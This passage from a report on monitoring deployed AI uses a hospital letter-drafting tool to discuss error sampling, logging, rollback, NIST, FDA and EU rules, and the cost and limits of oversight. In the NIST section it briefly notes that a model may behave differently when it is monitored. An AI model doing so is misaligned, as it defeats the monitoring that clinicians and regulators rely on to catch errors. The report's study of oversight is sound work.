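Suppose a new version makes two serious errors on the 3,900 records and the old version made three, with none in common. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the hospital's doctors have not had to look out for either of the new errors before. Clinicians should examine those two cases before anyone approves the update, although they still won't know what has changed for records outside the sample.

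After release, patients, treatments and record-keeping will change, and the correct answers will arrive late or not at all. A family doctor may notice a mistake weeks later and never report it. The quickest signal is how much of each draft doctors rewrite, but fewer changes could mean either that the drafts have improved or that the doctors have stopped reading them closely.

So clinicians also check 50 randomly chosen drafts a week against the records, and the hospital raises an alarm if they find five or more serious errors in 13 weeks. While the rate of serious errors stays at 1 in 500, the chance of a false alarm in any such period is about 1%. If the rate jumps to 1 in 100, the chance of an alarm within 13 weeks is about 78%. But in those 13 weeks the tool will produce 5,000 drafts, about 50 of them with serious errors. Doctors will correct many of these before signing, but the delay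 in detecting the change is probably the largest remaining risk in the plan.

For each draft, the hospital saves the text the model received, the configuration, the draft and the signed letter. Investigators will need these because they may not be able to reproduce an error or explain it from the model's weights. The hospital also counts how many drafts the tool produces. Pan and colleagues note that reports of AI incidents rarely come with such a count, so nobody can turn them into rates. If reported errors double after more wards start using the tool, it may only be because the hospital is producing twice as many drafts.

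The last step is to plan how to stop using a faulty version. Restoring the previous version is quickest, but it may no longer be available, so doctors must be able to write summaries themselves. If the tool saves 10 minutes a letter, turning it off adds about nine hours of work a day, and managers will be reluctant to do it unless they have planned for the extra staff time. A rollback does not correct letters already sent, but the saved records allow the hospital to find every letter drafted by the faulty version and check the most dangerous ones first.

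### Official requirements in late 2026

No official body asks for this exact list of steps, but several ask for parts of it. NIST, the agency whose appendix lists the differences between AI and traditional software, published a report on monitoring in March 2026 under the number AI 800-4. For this report, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. They sort monitoring into six categories:

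| Category | What an organisation would check |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
| Operations | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure |
| Human factors | Whether people find the system transparent and its outputs good |
| Security | Whether it is open to attack or misuse |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws, standards and other rules |
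| Large-scale impacts | Whether it benefits people more widely |

The report is mostly about what people don't know how to do, and it imposes no duties. Participants described a lack of trusted standards and of reliable correct answers to check outputs against. Logs are scattered across many computers, and a company that buys an AI product often can't see what its components do. A model may also behave differently when it is monitored. Some of the open questions are basic, such as who should do the monitoring, how often, and, as one participant asked, whether "continuous" really means continuous.

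Human factors made up a larger share of workshop participants' comments than of the published literature, which focused more on security. Rao and colleagues think this could mean research has neglected human factors. The hospital example supports that concern, since so much depends on how carefully doctors read the drafts.

NIST is also planning guidance for critical infrastructure such as power grids. An April 2026 concept note, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), lists deterministic behaviour, explainability and fail-safe operation among the sector's needs. Large language models are weak in all three. Some of the note's examples compensate for this with conventional protection, such as robots with redundant safety systems and deterministic controllers that bring them to a safe state.

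The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve some changes to a device in advance. A law passed in December 2022 allows a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Under the agency's guidance on AI software, first finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

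This works well for a company that plans to retrain its own classifier on new scans. It is harder to apply to a product built on another company's language model, because the manufacturer can't describe in advance how the next version of that model will behave.

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, which it said may pose risks that traditional software and earlier AI devices do not. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency considers it impractical to test every possible input. It is exploring an assessment modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first be tested on knowledge, communication and safe behaviour, and would then have to work in real or realistic clinical conditions. The amount of scrutiny would depend on how independently the device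 acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be.

The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says this monitoring might have to cover the underlying language model as well as the manufacturer's product. None of this is binding, and the comment period closed on 19 October. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that AI is among the agency's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year.

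The European Union's AI Act goes further because its duties are law. Providers of high-risk systems must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, and must report serious incidents to the authorities. After a "substantial modification", a high-risk system also needs a new conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified beforehand don't count as substantial, which is much the same principle as in the FDA's change control plans.

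These duties do not apply yet. A package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

International standards are moving in the same direction. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and supplements the industry's existing safety standards. For other industries, ISO and the IEC published a technical report earlier that year, ISO/IEC TR 5469, on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. The report sorts AI technologies into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class, the second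 needs additional methods that engineers can already identify, and no adequate methods are known for the third. The report sets no requirements, but ISO and the IEC have been developing a follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to include them.

### Do these measures reduce harm?

The case for these measures rests mostly on reasoning and on experience in other industries. Neither Khlaaf's framework nor NIST's monitoring report compares organisations that use these measures with those that don't.

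Bloomfield and Rushby cite Bishop's statistical model of aircraft fleets, in which finding and repairing faults makes flying considerably safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps flying in the meantime. This result comes from a calculation rather than field data. It may also overstate the benefit of repairs for AI systems, because it depends on repairs removing more danger than they add, and a retrained model can lose abilities it had before.

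There is little direct evidence. OpenAI tested its production safeguards after the Hugging Face attack, and the results support the use of guards, but the test was not independent. Few of the monitoring tools and methods that Naveed and colleagues reviewed came with an evaluation in live use.

The time that checks take is easier to estimate. Checking 50 drafts a week takes the hospital about 650 clinician hours a year, which is about a fifth of the 3,300 hours the tool saves. A small hospital with 2,000 summaries a year would save only 330 hours but would need the same 650 hours of checks to detect the same rise in errors as quickly, because the precision of a sample depends on the number of drafts checked and hardly at all on the size of the hospital. Small hospitals could pool their results, although pooled figures may not apply to each of them, as with Epic's sepsis model.

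Participants in NIST's workshops raised similar problems. Rao and colleagues report that monitoring can be expensive, especially for agents that work on long tasks, and that customers may not want to pay for it. Qualified staff are hard to find. One participant complained that it could take months to get permission for studies simple enough to be exempt from the full rules on human subjects.

Delay can harm patients too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers and AI companies, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but it supports the FDA's idea of judging a device by how independently it works and by the consequences of its errors. It also asks the agency not to treat software as a device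 if it falls outside the legal definition, as a tool that only drafts letters for doctors might.

Approving devices sooner and monitoring them more would reduce the delay but shift some of the risk to the first patients. Bloomfield and Rushby accept a similar arrangement for aircraft, where a short test period justifies the first year of flying and that year's record helps to justify the next. They accept it because engineers have already examined the design and have good reason to expect few faults. A hospital that relied on monitoring alone would have no such reason to expect few faults, and it would learn of a fivefold rise in errors only after dozens of faulty drafts.

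Monitoring also creates a privacy risk. The hospital's saved drafts are in effect a second copy of thousands of medical records. Removing names may not be enough, because timestamps and details of activity can identify people, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues. Deleting the copies after 30 days would limit the damage from a leak, but a family might not discover an error until months later. A reasonable compromise might be to keep the configuration and the signed letter, and let investigators rebuild the model's input from the hospital's main records, if those records keep a history of changes.

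The most worrying objection is that this paperwork could make people trust a system too much. Khlaaf gives the example of "red teaming", which in computer security means a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one. AI companies often use the term for trying to get harmful answers from a model, so a buyer may assume more protection than the tests provided. Participants in NIST's workshops worried about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people are under pressure to score well on it. If the hospital rewarded wards for making few changes to drafts, for example, doctors could meet the target by approving drafts without reading them.

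A doctor's signature can give false assurance in the same way. The hospital can test how well doctors check drafts by planting errors in some during a training exercise, though doctors will probably read more carefully there than at the end of a night shift. If they catch nine in ten planted errors, about four letters a year would go out with a serious error at the tolerated error rate, compared with about 20 if they catch only half.
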